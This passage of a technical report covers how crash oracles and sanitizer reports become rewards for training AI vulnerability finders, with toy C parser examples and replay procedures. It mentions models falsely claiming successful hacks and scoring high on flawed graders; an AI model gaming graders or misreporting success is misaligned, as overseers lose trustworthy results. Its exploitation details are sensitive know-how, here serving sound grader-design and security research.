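# Assertion failures, memory-leak reports and sanitizer noise as rewards for training AI bug finders

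## How a crash becomes a reward, and which crashes mislead

Fuzzing finds bugs by running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. AI developers now train language models on the same principle. The model writes an input, the program runs on it, and the model receives a reward if the program fails. The targets are mostly C and C++ programs, where a small mistake with memory can give an attacker control of a machine. To detect these mistakes, engineers compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that report a class of error, such as an out-of-bounds read, while the program runs.

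No person has to judge the result, which makes the method practical for training. But programs fail for many reasons, and an attacker can exploit only some of these failures. A developer's own consistency check may stop the program, a few bytes of memory may go unreleased, or a sanitizer may report an error that never happened. Anyone who trains a bug finder therefore needs a counting rule, a written policy on which reports earn reward and how much. The rule matters even when nobody cheats. This report focuses on that case, in which the program and the grader are unmodified and the signal is genuine.

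### From input to reward

A training task starts in a container, an isolated environment that holds the target program's source code and often a compiled copy. The model reads the code, looks for a bug and writes a proof of concept (PoC), an input file that should demonstrate the bug by making the program fail. A small program called a harness feeds the file to the target. An automatic check called a crash oracle then determines whether the submission succeeded and returns a score, commonly 1 or 0.

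The oracle has only an exit code or signal and some text to judge by. The exit code is a small number that a process returns when it ends, with 0 meaning success by convention. If the operating system kills the process instead, it records a signal, such as SIGSEGV when the process touches memory it may not use, or SIGABRT when the program calls the C function `abort()`. The text may include a sanitizer report, which names the error type and gives a stack trace, the list of functions active at the moment of failure. Graders often reduce this report to a crash signature, the error type plus the top few function names, to tell crashes apart.

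The model may see the evidence used to grade it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects, lets the agent submit a proof-of-concept input, look at the exit code and output, and revise its attempt. In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, a talk on building such tasks, Brumley (2026) favors grading by execution because models readily generate false claims of successful hacks, and a second language model's judgment of those claims is a poor substitute for running the input.

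Reinforcement learning then uses the score to change the model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on a large training run, describes a common method. The model makes 16 attempts at each task. In the simplest version, the advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the group's average, A<sub>i</sub> = R<sub>i</sub> − R̄. The update makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, and the training run drops the group. The calculation uses only the score, so an attempt that scored 1 for a bad reason is reinforced as much as one that scored 1 for a good reason.

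Each training step in *MiMo-V2.6* covers 1,568 tasks, and 4% of the task mix is cybersecurity. If every batch follows that mix, the oracle has to grade about a thousand security attempts per step, which is too many for people to review.

Those security tasks are examples of target reproduction, in which the model gets a description of one known bug and has to trigger that bug. The grader rejects other crashes, since an input can reach dozens of them in complex C and C++ projects. In open-ended discovery, the model looks for any bugs and there is no answer key, so a designer may be tempted to use a naive oracle, which counts any abnormal exit or sanitizer message as a success. Brumley points out that a model can then collect the reward repeatedly by rediscovering the easiest flaw in the program.

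### The sanitizers

Four sanitizers produce most of the relevant reports. All of them come from the LLVM compiler project, whose C and C++ compiler is Clang.

AddressSanitizer (ASan) detects reads and writes outside a heap block, stack variable or global, uses of memory after the program has freed it, and double frees. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation states that the typical slowdown is twofold and that the tool gives no false alarms. ASan stops the program at the first error because memory corruption leaves the program in an inconsistent state, which could make later reports misleading.

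LeakSanitizer (LSan) looks for heap memory that the program allocated, never freed and can no longer reach. According to LLVM's *LeakSanitizer* documentation, it adds almost no overhead until the process ends, when it runs an extra detection phase. LSan is also part of ASan, which enables it by default on Linux, so a team that compiles with ASan there and sets no options will get leak reports whether or not it wants them.

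MemorySanitizer (MSan) detects decisions that depend on memory the program never set, such as a branch on an uninitialised variable. It has to observe every write, so all the code in the process, including libraries, needs MSan's checks. LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* documentation warns that code without them may cause false reports. Leaving MSan out would still be a substantial loss, since uninitialised values account for 19.0% of the tasks that Wang and colleagues collected, second only to heap over-reads at 30.4%.

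UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) checks for operations that the C and C++ standards leave undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer or shifting a number by more bits than it has. According to LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* documentation, most of these checks print a message and let the program continue. A build option can make a failed check end the program, or execute a trap instruction that typically kills it with SIGILL or SIGTRAP. Some optional checks flag well-defined operations, such as unsigned overflow, because programmers often do not intend them.

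ASan, LSan and UBSan can share a build. MSan can share one with UBSan, and LLVM's source file for the MSan runtime, *msan.cpp*, has code for that combination. Clang won't compile a program with both ASan and MSan, so full coverage takes at least two builds, and the same PoC can fail in one and run cleanly in the other.

### What the exit code gives away

The sanitizers' default exit codes are inconsistent. LLVM's *sanitizer_flags.inc*, which lists the options common to all sanitizers, sets the exit code after an error to 1, but individual tools can override it. The developer haasn, in *Inconsistent and mostly undocumented default exit codes*, had to search the source code to find out which ones did. The stand-alone version of LSan used 23. MSan used 77, which by a GNU convention means "skip this test", so an automated test system had been ignoring MSan failures for a long time before haasn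 noticed. Schmaus (2020), in *[msan] Do not use 77 as exit code, instead use 1*, fixed the clash, and the current MSan source no longer sets a code of its own. Older compilers still have the old behaviour.

libFuzzer, LLVM's fuzzing engine, adds codes of its own. Many harnesses link against it, so it often runs the PoC. It uses 77 for bugs that it reports itself and 70 for timeouts, as LLVM's *FuzzerFlags.def* records.

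| Tool | Default exit code when it finds something |
|---|---|
| ASan, including its leak check | 1 |
| LSan, stand-alone | 23 |
| MSan | 1 (77 before December 2020) |
| UBSan | none of its own, since the program continues; 1 if set to halt |
| libFuzzer, own bug reports | 77 |
| libFuzzer, timeouts | 70 |

By default, the sanitizers catch SIGSEGV and print a report, but they leave SIGABRT alone. libFuzzer catches SIGABRT as well, so a program that aborts on purpose becomes a libFuzzer finding with exit code 77. On Android and Apple systems, the sanitizers themselves end by calling `abort()`, so a heap overflow and a failed assertion can leave the same signal. Exit code 1 is also what many ordinary programs return when they reject a malformed file. An oracle that checks only how the process ended cannot separate these cases.

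### Bugs, vulnerabilities and two ways to be misled

A bug is any behaviour the program's developers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone break a security guarantee, for instance by reading another user's data or taking a service offline. This requires that an attacker's input can reach the bug in the program as people run it. An exploitable vulnerability is one that an attacker can turn into a working attack against the deployed program, with its defences in place.

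Brumley describes exploitation as a ladder. The attacker triggers the flaw, crashes the program, gains the ability to read and write memory at will, and finally runs code of their choice. A crash shows that the program has a fault, but not that an attacker can control the target or access its data.

His results on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, show that a model can trigger many flaws without managing to exploit any. The test set contained 41 flaws that an expert had confirmed by hand to be exploitable. Gemini and Kimi triggered roughly half of them but used none to run code. Anthropic's Mythos triggered 39 and used 30 to run code. Because every flaw in the set was exploitable, the gap between triggering a flaw and running code measures the models' skill at exploitation. It doesn't measure what share of crashes in ordinary software are exploitable. That share is presumably much lower,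 since nobody has selected those crashes for exploitability.

A crash oracle can mislead by producing false reports or low-value ones. A false report occurs when a sanitizer reports an error that did not happen. The LLVM project does not expect false reports from ASan or UBSan, so in practice they are mainly a concern with MSan. A low-value report describes a real fault that gives an attacker little or nothing, such as a seven-byte memory leak in a program that exits a moment later.

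False reports and low-value reports need different remedies. A false report is a measurement error, and a better build can remove it. Better tools won't remove a low-value report, because the fault is real, so someone has to decide how much it matters. That depends partly on the setting. For example, a seven-byte leak matters more in a server that repeats it on every request and runs for months.

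### One parser, six inputs

The toy parser below illustrates the differences. It reads the first byte of its input as a command. The function `lib_sum` belongs to an outside library that predates MSan, and it always fills in its result.

```c
#include <assert.h>
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stdio.h>
#include <stdlib.h>
#include <string.h>

void lib_sum(const uint8_t *p, size_t n, uint32_t *out);

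void parse(const uint8_t *p, size_t len)
{
    if (len < 5) return;
    switch (p[0]) {
    case 'H': {                        /* copy a name */
        char *buf = malloc(8);
        memcpy(buf, p + 1, len - 1);   /* no length check */
        printf("%.8s\n", buf);
        free(buf);
        break;
    }
    case 'A':                          /* version digit */
        assert(p[1] <= '9');
        break;
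    case 'X':                          /* unknown format: stop */
        if (p[1] != '1') abort();
        break;
    case 'L': {                        /* print a tag */
        char *tag = malloc(7);
        memcpy(tag, p + 1, 4);
        tag[4] = 0;
        puts(tag);                     /* never freed */
        break;
    }
    case 'S': {                        /* checksum */
        uint32_t sum;
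        lib_sum(p + 1, len - 1, &sum);
        if (sum == 0) puts("empty");
        break;
    }
    case 'N': {                        /* next number */
        int n;
        memcpy(&n, p + 1, sizeof n);
        n += 1;
        printf("%d\n", n);
        break;
    }
    }
}
```

Suppose the team makes one build with UBSan and ASan, which includes LSan, and a second with MSan but without MSan's checks in `lib_sum`. Both are debug builds, which include the `assert` checks that release builds, the versions users run, commonly omit. The table gives the results on Linux with default settings, first for a plain harness that reads a file and calls `parse`, then for a libFuzzer harness. A shell reports death by SIGABRT as exit status 134.

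| Input | Build | Main message | Plain harness | libFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow: `H` and 16 letters | ASan | `AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow` | 1 | 1 |
| Assertion: `Azzzz` | either | `Assertion ... failed` | SIGABRT | 77 |
| Abort: `Xzzzz` | either | none from the parser | SIGABRT | 77 |
| Leak: `Lzzzz` | ASan | `LeakSanitizer: detected memory leaks` | 1 | 77 |
| Library: `Szzzz` | MSan | `MemorySanitizer: use-of-uninitialized-value` | 1 | 1 |
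| Arithmetic: `N` and the bytes of 2147483647 | UBSan | `runtime error: signed integer overflow` | 0 | 0 |

Only the overflow input points to a flaw that could give an attacker control of memory, because the attacker chooses both the length and the content of what `memcpy` writes past the end of an eight-byte buffer. The 16 letters in this PoC would do no damage in the release build, since the standard allocator on 64-bit Linux provides 24 usable bytes for an 8-byte request. But a longer input of the same form would overwrite whatever lies next to the buffer.

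The library input gives a false report. `lib_sum` wrote the checksum, but MSan could not detect the write and still treats `sum` as uninitialised. The leak is real but tiny. The arithmetic input makes the parser print a wrong number, but nothing else in the program depends on that number. The assertion guards a version digit that the parser never uses again. In the abort case, the program handles an unknown format as its author intended, although a similar abort in a shared server could let one user cut off the others.

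A naive oracle gives a reward of 1 for each of the six inputs. Five of them end the process abnormally, and the oracle counts the arithmetic input because it prints a message. An oracle that checks only the exit status would skip the arithmetic input by default. Chromium's *libFuzzer Integration Reference* explains that UBSan does not crash by default and that ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running fuzzers at scale, sets `halt_on_error=1` to make it do so. With that option, the arithmetic input exits with 1, the same code as the overflow. The names of libFuzzer's saved files do not separate the cases well either. LLVM's *LibFuzzer.rst* says that the engine stops fuzzing at any crash or sanitizer failure and typically saves the input under a name that begins with `crash-`, `leak-` or `timeout-`. The leak gets its own prefix, but the overflow shares `crash-` with the assertion, the abort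 and the false MSan report.

Giving every crash the same reward favours whichever bugs are easiest to find. Triggering the assertion takes five bytes and reading one line, whereas finding a heap overflow in a real codebase may require following a length field through many functions. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) examined the general problem by putting realistic mistakes into the automatic graders of mathematics, tool-call and coding tasks. Simple optimisation methods then produced behaviour that scored high, because the graders wrongly accepted it, but was seldom correct. The experiments were small and controlled, and none used a crash oracle, so they are evidence that the mechanism exists but don't show how strong it is in bug finding.

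## Assertion failures and intentional aborts

Two of the toy parser's six inputs, `Azzzz` and `Xzzzz`, made the program stop itself without exposing a memory-handling flaw. Many deliberate stops in real software are just as harmless. Others happen at the point where the version users run would start to corrupt memory, and some let an attacker take a server offline. The error message often looks the same in all these cases, so a grader usually has to rerun the input in a different build to tell them apart.

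### What happens when an assertion fails

An assertion records a developer's belief that a condition always holds at a certain line. In C, `assert(n < size)` checks the condition and, if it is false, prints the expression, file and line number, then calls `abort()`. The failure shows that the program reached a state its developer thought impossible, but memory may still be intact.

Defining the macro `NDEBUG` at compile time turns every `assert` into an empty expression. The build tool CMake defines it in its standard Release configuration, for example. The program then skips the condition, including any side effects. A line such as `assert(pop(&stack) == 0)` removes an element in the debug build but not in the release build, so the two builds can have different bugs. `NDEBUG` has no effect on an explicit `abort()`, or on a project's own assertion macros unless their definitions refer to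 it. Some projects always keep assertions enabled. QEMU, which runs virtual machines, fails to compile with `NDEBUG` defined.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has two main macros. `CHECK` enforces its condition in every build, while `DCHECK` normally does so only in debug builds. V8 uses the same pair of names. Chromium's *CHECK(), DCHECK() and NOTREACHED()*, a guide for its developers, recommends `CHECK` by default and reserves `DCHECK` for conditions that cost too much to test in production. One of its examples shows what is at stake:

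```cpp
auto it = container.find(key);
CHECK(it != container.end());
*it = Foo();
```

If the key is missing, `it` points just past the last element, and the third line writes there. The `CHECK` stops the process before the write. With `DCHECK` instead, the debug build would stop at the same line, but the release build would make the invalid write.

The user's browser would therefore also have stopped at a failed `CHECK`, but would have kept running in an unexpected state after a failed `DCHECK`. The guide warns that continuing in this way "frequently presents security vulnerabilities". Boström (2023) gave developers the same warning in *Updated styleguide re. CHECK()s and friends*, which announced the preference for `CHECK`.

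### Other deliberate stops

Rust and Go check array indexes at run time. If an index is out of range, the program panics, meaning it prints an error and normally exits, with code 101 in Rust and 2 in Go. Fuzzing harnesses for Rust usually convert the panic into an abort so the fuzzer records it. The check comes before the access, so the panic prevents the memory error, and the main remaining concern is denial of service. Hardened C++ containers work similarly. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* calls an out-of-range index into a hardened `std::vector` "a safe crash" and treats it as a functional bug.

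Allocator and stack-protector aborts are different because they often happen after memory has been corrupted. The GNU C Library, the standard C library on most Linux systems, stores bookkeeping data next to heap blocks and checks it during calls such as `free`. If the data is inconsistent, the library prints a message such as `free(): invalid pointer` or `malloc(): corrupted top size` and aborts. The stack protector places a secret value between a function's local buffers and its return address, and checks it just before the function returns. If the value has changed, something has already written past its bounds, and the program prints `*** stack smashing detected ***` and aborts.

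The GNU C Library's security policy classifies both mechanisms as countermeasures and states that the original vulnerability still needs fixing. A grader that discards every SIGABRT would lose some of its best evidence. It should instead rerun the input under ASan, which can often identify the faulty write itself. A program can also abort because it has run out of memory, so the grader has to check the abort message before classifying the abort as memory corruption.

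Operating-system kernels also stop themselves intentionally. Windows calls this a bugcheck and shows a blue screen with a stop code. The code `KERNEL_SECURITY_CHECK_FAILURE` means that the kernel found corruption in a critical data structure, while `MANUALLY_INITIATED_CRASH` means that someone requested the crash. Both stop the whole machine, so even a bugcheck without corruption can be a denial of service if an ordinary user can trigger it. The DeepBinary grader excludes intentional bugchecks, while the FuzzingBrain-Bench grader accepts assertion failures.

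### Four assertions of different value

The most serious case is a debug-only assertion that guards memory, because the check is absent from the program that users run. *Checking asserts* (petermcneeley, 2026) reports an influx of security bugs found with AI assistance in Dawn, the graphics library that Chromium uses. Existing assertions would have caught some of these bugs if they had been active in release builds. Another group of bugs involved `switch` statements that assumed a variable held one of the listed values. The compiler may translate such a statement into a table of jump addresses. An unlisted value then selects an address from outside the table, which can give an attacker control of execution.

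Dawn's developers responded by turning the "unreachable" markers after such statements into release checks, which added about two instructions per `switch`. They also decided to promote certain low-overhead assertions to release checks. The same input can therefore corrupt memory in one version of Dawn and cause a safe crash in the next, so a grader has to judge it against the version the task specifies.

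A release assertion can work as intended and still do harm by stopping a server. MITRE's *CWE-617*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this a reachable assertion. Its example is a server with many simultaneous connections, where an assertion failure on one drops all the others. Such a failure is a denial of service if an attacker can trigger it and its effects extend beyond the attacker's own session. The trigger may be trivial. In one real case the entry lists, an API server for a language-model library crashed on an empty prompt.

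BIND, a widely used DNS server, had several such flaws in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5946* describes one, which Red Hat rated Important, in which remote attackers could make the server fail an assertion and exit by sending DNS messages with unusual class values. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13204* (2026) lists another, an assertion failure that occurred while BIND validated certain DNS security records. Its severity score is 7.5 out of 10, based on an attack that works over the network without a login and has a high impact on availability but none on confidentiality or integrity. A rule that rewards only memory corruption would give no credit for finding either flaw.

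When a compiler run locally from the command line fails an internal assertion on a strange source file, the user gets an error message and no output, and nobody else is affected. Under GCC's security policy, the compiler itself has a potential security issue only if it generates vulnerable code from trusted, conforming source code that lacks the vulnerability. If a website runs the same tool on strangers' uploads inside a shared, long-lived process, an abort can interrupt other users, although the better fix may be to run each job in a separate process.

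**The assertion itself can be wrong.** The toy parser asserts that a version digit is no greater than `'9'`. If a later edition of the file format allowed the letters A to F, a valid file would fail the assertion. The release build would handle the file correctly, and the developer would fix the problem by changing the assertion. If the mistaken assertion shipped in a server, it would fall under the second case, because it could stop the service.

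Debug code can itself cause the memory error that a sanitizer reports. In the SQLite User Forum thread *When will/were recent "sqlite3 new security issues CVEs" be addressed?* (2020), SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, described CVE-2020-11656 as a use-after-free that occurred only in debugging builds. According to another post in the thread, the debug code read the freed memory on purpose, so that ASan or a similar tool would alert developers to a data structure they had forgotten to clean up. The forgotten cleanup was a real mistake, but release builds never made the faulty read. An ASan report from a debug build can therefore be accurate but describe an error that users of release builds cannot encounter.

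### Bounties for failed debug checks

The strongest evidence against ignoring assertion failures comes from V8. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 344 known vulnerabilities, 103 of them in V8 and the rest in Firefox's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. OpenAI has used it to evaluate its newest models. Each task specifies an expected error type. One of these types is `DCHECK`, which the paper defines as the failure of a debug or runtime invariant.

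SEC-bench's results page for a run with GPT-5.4 lists the error type and bounty for each of the 103 V8 instances. The type is `DCHECK`, a failed debug assertion, for 21 of them, so a rule that rejected every failed assertion would reject a fifth of the V8 set. Seventeen of the 21 have bounties, which range from $2,000 to $12,000 and total $137,500. Eight of the 21 are type confusions, in which the program treats an object of one type as another, and five are out-of-bounds reads or writes. Two are described only as "Debug assertion failure", yet each has an $8,000 bounty.

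The benchmark's verification process ran each instance's PoC on two builds. The vulnerable build had to produce the expected error type at least once in several runs. The second build, which had the developers' patch and the same configuration, had to produce no valid crash in any run. These checks confirm that the assertion failure is reproducible and that the security fix removes it, but neither requires the PoC to corrupt memory with assertions off. For most of the 21, the main evidence of security value is therefore Google's decision to pay for the report, and a report can contain analysis that goes well beyond the PoC.

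The sample is also highly selective, because the V8 instances came mainly from fixed, high-priority security reports that someone had already judged to be security bugs. The share of all V8 assertion failures that deserve a bounty could be far lower than 17 in 21. The payments also suggest that these findings are worth less on average. The 17 received about $8,100 each on average, compared with about $20,300 for the other 69 paid reports. Still, the data do show that a failed debug check can be the only visible sign of a bug worth thousands of dollars.

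Chromium's *Security for Agents*, written for AI systems that look for bugs in the browser, accepts a `DCHECK` failure in V8 as proof of a possible code-execution bug. It says that not all such failures are security bugs but recommends assuming they are until there is good reason to think otherwise. This caution makes sense for V8 because it compiles JavaScript from untrusted websites into machine code that often relies on assumptions about types and sizes that the release build doesn't check again.

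A grader for target reproduction can't accept every deliberate stop, even in V8. Lee and colleagues describe an attempt in which GPT-5.5 had to trigger a memory error that ASan would report. Its PoC instead hit a trap for supposedly unreachable code and exited with 133, the shell's code for SIGTRAP. The patched build hit the same trap, so the PoC had not demonstrated the target bug. Across the V8 tasks, counting any crash as a success gave GPT-5.5 58 successes instead of the correct 49, and Claude Opus 4.6 42 instead of 23. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 26 successes to 16.

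Assertion reports do have one advantage for this kind of grading, which is that they give the exact file and line of the failure. The paper's preferred grader, a language model that reads the output from the vulnerable build, the patched build and the latest version, made no errors on the two browser engines. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the exact locations in ASan and `DCHECK` reports.

### Projects that exclude aborts

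Many projects with mature security processes don't treat most intentional aborts as vulnerabilities. Chromium's FAQ classifies denial of service as a stability problem, and hitting a `CHECK` earns no bounty. Chromium's advice to AI agents also lists `DCHECK` failures outside V8 as non-bugs. Other projects decide based on who can trigger the abort, or when. Under QEMU's *Security*, the decision depends on what privileges the attacker needs inside the guest virtual machine. Wasmtime runs WebAssembly code in a sandbox, and its policy, *What is considered a security vulnerability?*, distinguishes between compiling the code and running it.

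| Project | Excluded | May count as a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | `CHECK` failures anywhere; `DCHECK` failures outside V8 | `DCHECK` failures in V8 |
| QEMU | Aborts that need kernel or root privileges in the guest | Aborts that an unprivileged guest account can trigger |
| Wasmtime | Panics and aborts while compiling WebAssembly | Panics and aborts while running it |
| GCC | Crashes of the compiler | Vulnerable output from sound source code |
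| GNU C Library | Crashes that break no real service | Crashes that take down a server in a real application |

QEMU's distinction makes sense because someone with root access to a virtual machine can already shut it down, so they gain nothing by crashing it, whereas an ordinary user doesn't have that power. Berrangé wrote the rule down in *docs* in July 2026, but the practice is older. In a mailing-list exchange archived by Openwall (2020), a member of the security team said that assertion failures normally did not merit a CVE, a public vulnerability identifier, if only privileged users could trigger them. The team made an exception for the bug under discussion because an unprivileged user might have been able to trigger it with malformed network packets.

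SQLite's developers apply similar reasoning to database queries. They do not consider a query that crashes the database a new vulnerability, because an attacker who can run arbitrary SQL can already overload it. The PDFio library's *Security Policy* goes further and excludes denial of service in general, on the ground that the library provides no service and any server using it must protect itself. This division of labour between maintainers may be sensible, but a team training a bug finder to target the server might reasonably disagree.

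These exclusions conflict with the V8 bounties less than they appear to. Most of them concern a check that ships to users and stops the program safely, while the V8 bounties seem mostly to reward failures whose check would be missing from the user's browser. Chromium's exclusion of other `DCHECK` failures is harder to reconcile with its own developer guide, which warns that any of them may hide a vulnerability. Dawn's developers, who work outside V8, found some that did. The exclusion most likely means that, outside V8, a reporter must show the resulting memory error and not only the failed assertion. A grader can apply the same standard automatically.

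### Replaying the input with assertions off

The deciding test runs the same PoC in a build that lacks the debug assertions but has ASan.

1. Reproduce the original failure several times, and save the message and stack trace. If the message comes from the allocator or stack protector, treat it as likely memory corruption from the start.
2. Build the same source revision in its release configuration with ASan added. For a typical C program, this means compiling with `-DNDEBUG -fsanitize=address`. For Chromium and V8, the settings are `is_debug=false`, `is_asan=true` and `dcheck_always_on=false`. The last one matters because, as Chromium's *PSA* explains, `dcheck_always_on` can keep these checks active in a build that is otherwise not a debug build.
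3. Keep every check that users have. Removing a `CHECK`, or one of BIND's release assertions, would create memory errors that no attacker could reach.
4. Confirm that the debug assertions are really gone, for instance by running an input that is known to trigger a harmless one. Some projects have their own switches, such as SQLite's `SQLITE_DEBUG`.
5. Run the PoC several times with leak detection off, so that an unrelated leak doesn't change the exit code. Then read the result.

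| Result of the replay | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| ASan reports an out-of-bounds access, use-after-free or double free | The assertion was guarding memory | Count a memory error, using ASan's crash signature |
| SIGSEGV at an address close to zero | The program followed a null pointer | Treat it as a possible denial of service |
| The program stops itself again | The check ships to users | Ask who can trigger it and who else it affects |
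| The program hangs or exhausts memory | The assertion was preventing runaway work | Treat it as a possible denial of service |
| The program exits normally | The assertion was harmless or wrong, or the damage needs more steps | Give no automatic credit, and review V8-like targets |

The first row requires a quick look at the stack trace, because the program runs further without the assertion and may reach a second, unrelated bug. In open-ended discovery that bug still deserves credit, but in target reproduction it may be the wrong one. For the second row, Chromium's FAQ gives a usable threshold. It treats null-pointer accesses at small, fixed offsets as unexploitable, because the platforms Chrome supports never map the first 32 KB of memory.

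The answer in the third row depends on how people deploy the program, so another run cannot determine it. For each target, a team can record in advance whether the input comes from an untrusted party, what privileges that party needs, and whether one process serves several users. The grader can then apply the conditions for CWE-617 without a person reviewing each crash.

On the toy parser, the test takes a few commands. Here `main.c` is the plain harness, and `-lsum` links the outside library.

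```sh
clang -g -O1 -DNDEBUG -fsanitize=address main.c parser.c -lsum -o replay
export ASAN_OPTIONS=detect_leaks=0
printf 'Azzzz' > a.bin; ./replay a.bin; echo $?    # 0
printf 'Xzzzz' > x.bin; ./replay x.bin; echo $?    # 134
```

With `NDEBUG` defined, the parser exits normally on the assertion input, so that input earns no reward. It still ends in SIGABRT on the abort input, because `NDEBUG` doesn't disable explicit calls to `abort()`. The value of the abort input depends on whether the parser runs in a shared server.

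A grader has to read the error type in an AddressSanitizer (ASan) report, not just search the output for the word "AddressSanitizer". With the option `handle_abort=1`, ASan also prints a report when a program aborts on purpose, and labels the error `ABRT`.

A small change turns the harmless assertion into a dangerous one. Suppose the parser used the version digit to look up a character in a ten-byte table:

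```c
static const char level[10] = "011223344";

case 'A':
    assert(p[1] <= '9');
    putchar(level[p[1] - '0']);
    break;
```

The input `A::::` fails the assertion in the debug build with the same message as before. The colon follows `9` in ASCII, so the parser would use index 10, one byte past the end of the table. In the replay, ASan reports `global-buffer-overflow` and the program exits with 1. The two versions of the parser produce almost identical debug output, and only the replay shows that one of them reads out of bounds.

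### What the replay misses

ASan might not detect the overflow from the original input, `Azzzz`, even in the modified parser. It detects overflows by surrounding each variable with a strip of forbidden memory, but the letter `z` leads to index 74, which is past the strip around such a small table. The read may therefore land in another valid variable and go unreported. The bug is the same, but this input is a poor PoC for it. A training environment can handle this by showing the model the replay result, letting it revise its input, and basing the reward on the memory error.

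Type confusion in V8 creates a harder problem. Suppose some optimised code expects an object whose first field holds a number, and a script supplies one whose first field holds a pointer. In the debug build, a `DCHECK` on the object's type stops the program. The release build reads the pointer as a number. Because this read stays inside a live object, ASan reports nothing, and a PoC that ends there exits normally. An attacker would go on to use the misread number, which reveals an object's address, and the reverse confusion, which can make V8 accept a number of the attacker's choice as a pointer. Memory corruption begins only after these steps.

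ASan can also miss memory errors inside V8. The engine manages its own heap for JavaScript objects, and the machine code it generates at run time contains no ASan checks, so a write to one object can overwrite another without a report. Two of the 21 `DCHECK` instances are "hole leaks", in which a script obtains an internal marker that V8 uses for missing array elements and should never expose to scripts. Obtaining the marker is not a memory error, but attackers have used it to cause one.

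*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark built on 41 V8 bugs, can test for these later steps. It runs submissions on debug and release builds, with and without ASan, but it also asks the model to demonstrate specific abilities. To test whether a script can find an object's address, for example, the grader creates a new object, passes it to a function the model wrote, and compares the returned address with the real one. To test whether the script can read V8's heap, the grader places a random number there and checks whether the function returns it. The grader repeats these tests with different memory layouts, so a lucky guess or a fixed address fails.

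Such tests can give credit for bugs that never produce an ASan report, but passing them takes much more skill. Lee and Brumley found that publicly available models rarely produced a crash from bugs in V8's optimising compiler and never gained any of the tested abilities from one. If a training run required this level of proof for every failed `DCHECK`, most attempts on such bugs would score zero and teach the model little. Requiring only the replay would miss many of the same bugs. For V8 and similar engines, a normal exit therefore does not settle whether a failed `DCHECK` points to a serious bug, and the safest course is to give no automatic reward and keep the finding for expert review.

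Bugs that depend on timing can also disappear in the replay, because ASan slows the program and changes its memory layout. Repeating the replay helps, as does running it on the release build without ASan. Neither build reliably catches the use of uninitialised memory, so detecting it requires MSan.

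## Memory-leak reports and undefined-behaviour warnings

A failed assertion stops the program, but after a leak or an arithmetic warning the program usually finishes its work and the sanitizer adds a message. These reports matter for security mainly when a leak recurs until a server runs out of memory, or when the program later uses a miscalculated number as a size or an index. A grader can test for both by rerunning the input under different conditions.

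### How LeakSanitizer finds a leak

A memory leak has nothing to do with an information leak, which exposes secret data to an attacker. MaskRay (2023), an LLVM developer, explains how LeakSanitizer (LSan) finds heap blocks to which the program has lost every pointer. The tool intercepts calls such as `malloc` and `free`, so it has a record of every live heap block. When the process is about to exit, it searches much as a garbage collector would:

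1. It suspends all threads.
2. It scans the places from which the program can start following pointers: global variables and each thread's stack, registers and thread-local storage. Any aligned word that looks like an address inside a live heap block counts as a pointer to that block.
3. It scans the blocks it has found in the same way, then the blocks those point to, until it finds no new ones.
4. It reports every live block that it never reached.

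LSan labels each lost block as a direct or an indirect leak. If a program loses its only pointer to the first node of a three-node list, the first node is a direct leak and the other two are indirect, because a leaked block still points to each of them. Fixing the direct leak often, but not always, fixes the rest. If the lost blocks point to each other in a ring, LSan labels all of them indirect, so a grader that counts only direct leaks would miss them.

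The stack trace in a leak report shows where the program allocated the memory, since no single line marks where the program should have freed it. LSan groups leaks by this trace. If a parser fails to free a structure whose ten fields it allocated on ten different lines, the report can have eleven entries for one missing call. Rewarding each entry could therefore reward the same mistake eleven times.

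The summary line can also mislead a grader. In LLVM's example of a seven-byte leak in an ASan build, the last line begins `SUMMARY: AddressSanitizer`, as it would for a heap overflow. Only the words after it, `7 byte(s) leaked in 1 allocation(s)`, identify the leak.

LSan also misses some leaks, because an old pointer, or an integer that happens to match a lost block's address, can make the block look reachable. In one of MaskRay's examples, a C++ program adds three heap-allocated arrays to a vector and removes two without freeing them. The vector's storage still holds the two old addresses, so LSan can overlook both leaks. Leftover values on the stack have the same effect. These values vary with the compiler and its settings, so the same input can produce a leak report in one build and none in another.

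### When libFuzzer checks for leaks

A fuzzer runs many inputs in one process, so a leak check when the process exits wouldn't show which input caused a leak. A full scan after every input would be too slow. LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation describes a compromise in which the engine counts calls to `malloc` and `free`, and scans only if the numbers don't match.

If an input causes more allocations than frees, libFuzzer runs it again with LSan's tracking off, according to the source code on codebrowser.dev. It starts the full leak scan only if the second run also has a surplus. This screens out one-time allocations, such as a lookup table that a library builds on first use and then keeps. If the library has lost its pointer to the table, LSan can still report it when the process exits. The process then exits with ASan's code, 1, instead of the 77 that libFuzzer uses for leaks it finds itself.

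A program can allocate more memory than it frees without leaking. One LLVM test harness allocates an integer for each input and stores the pointer in a global array, so the program can still reach every integer and nothing leaks. After about 1,000 full leak scans, libFuzzer stops checking each input and prints a message that the target is probably accumulating memory in global state.

The test harness stops at 10,000 integers. A denial of service depends on memory use growing, but LSan detects unreachable memory. If a server added an entry to a global cache for every request and never removed any, it would eventually run out of memory, and LSan would not report a leak because the entries would still be reachable.

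### False and irrelevant leak reports

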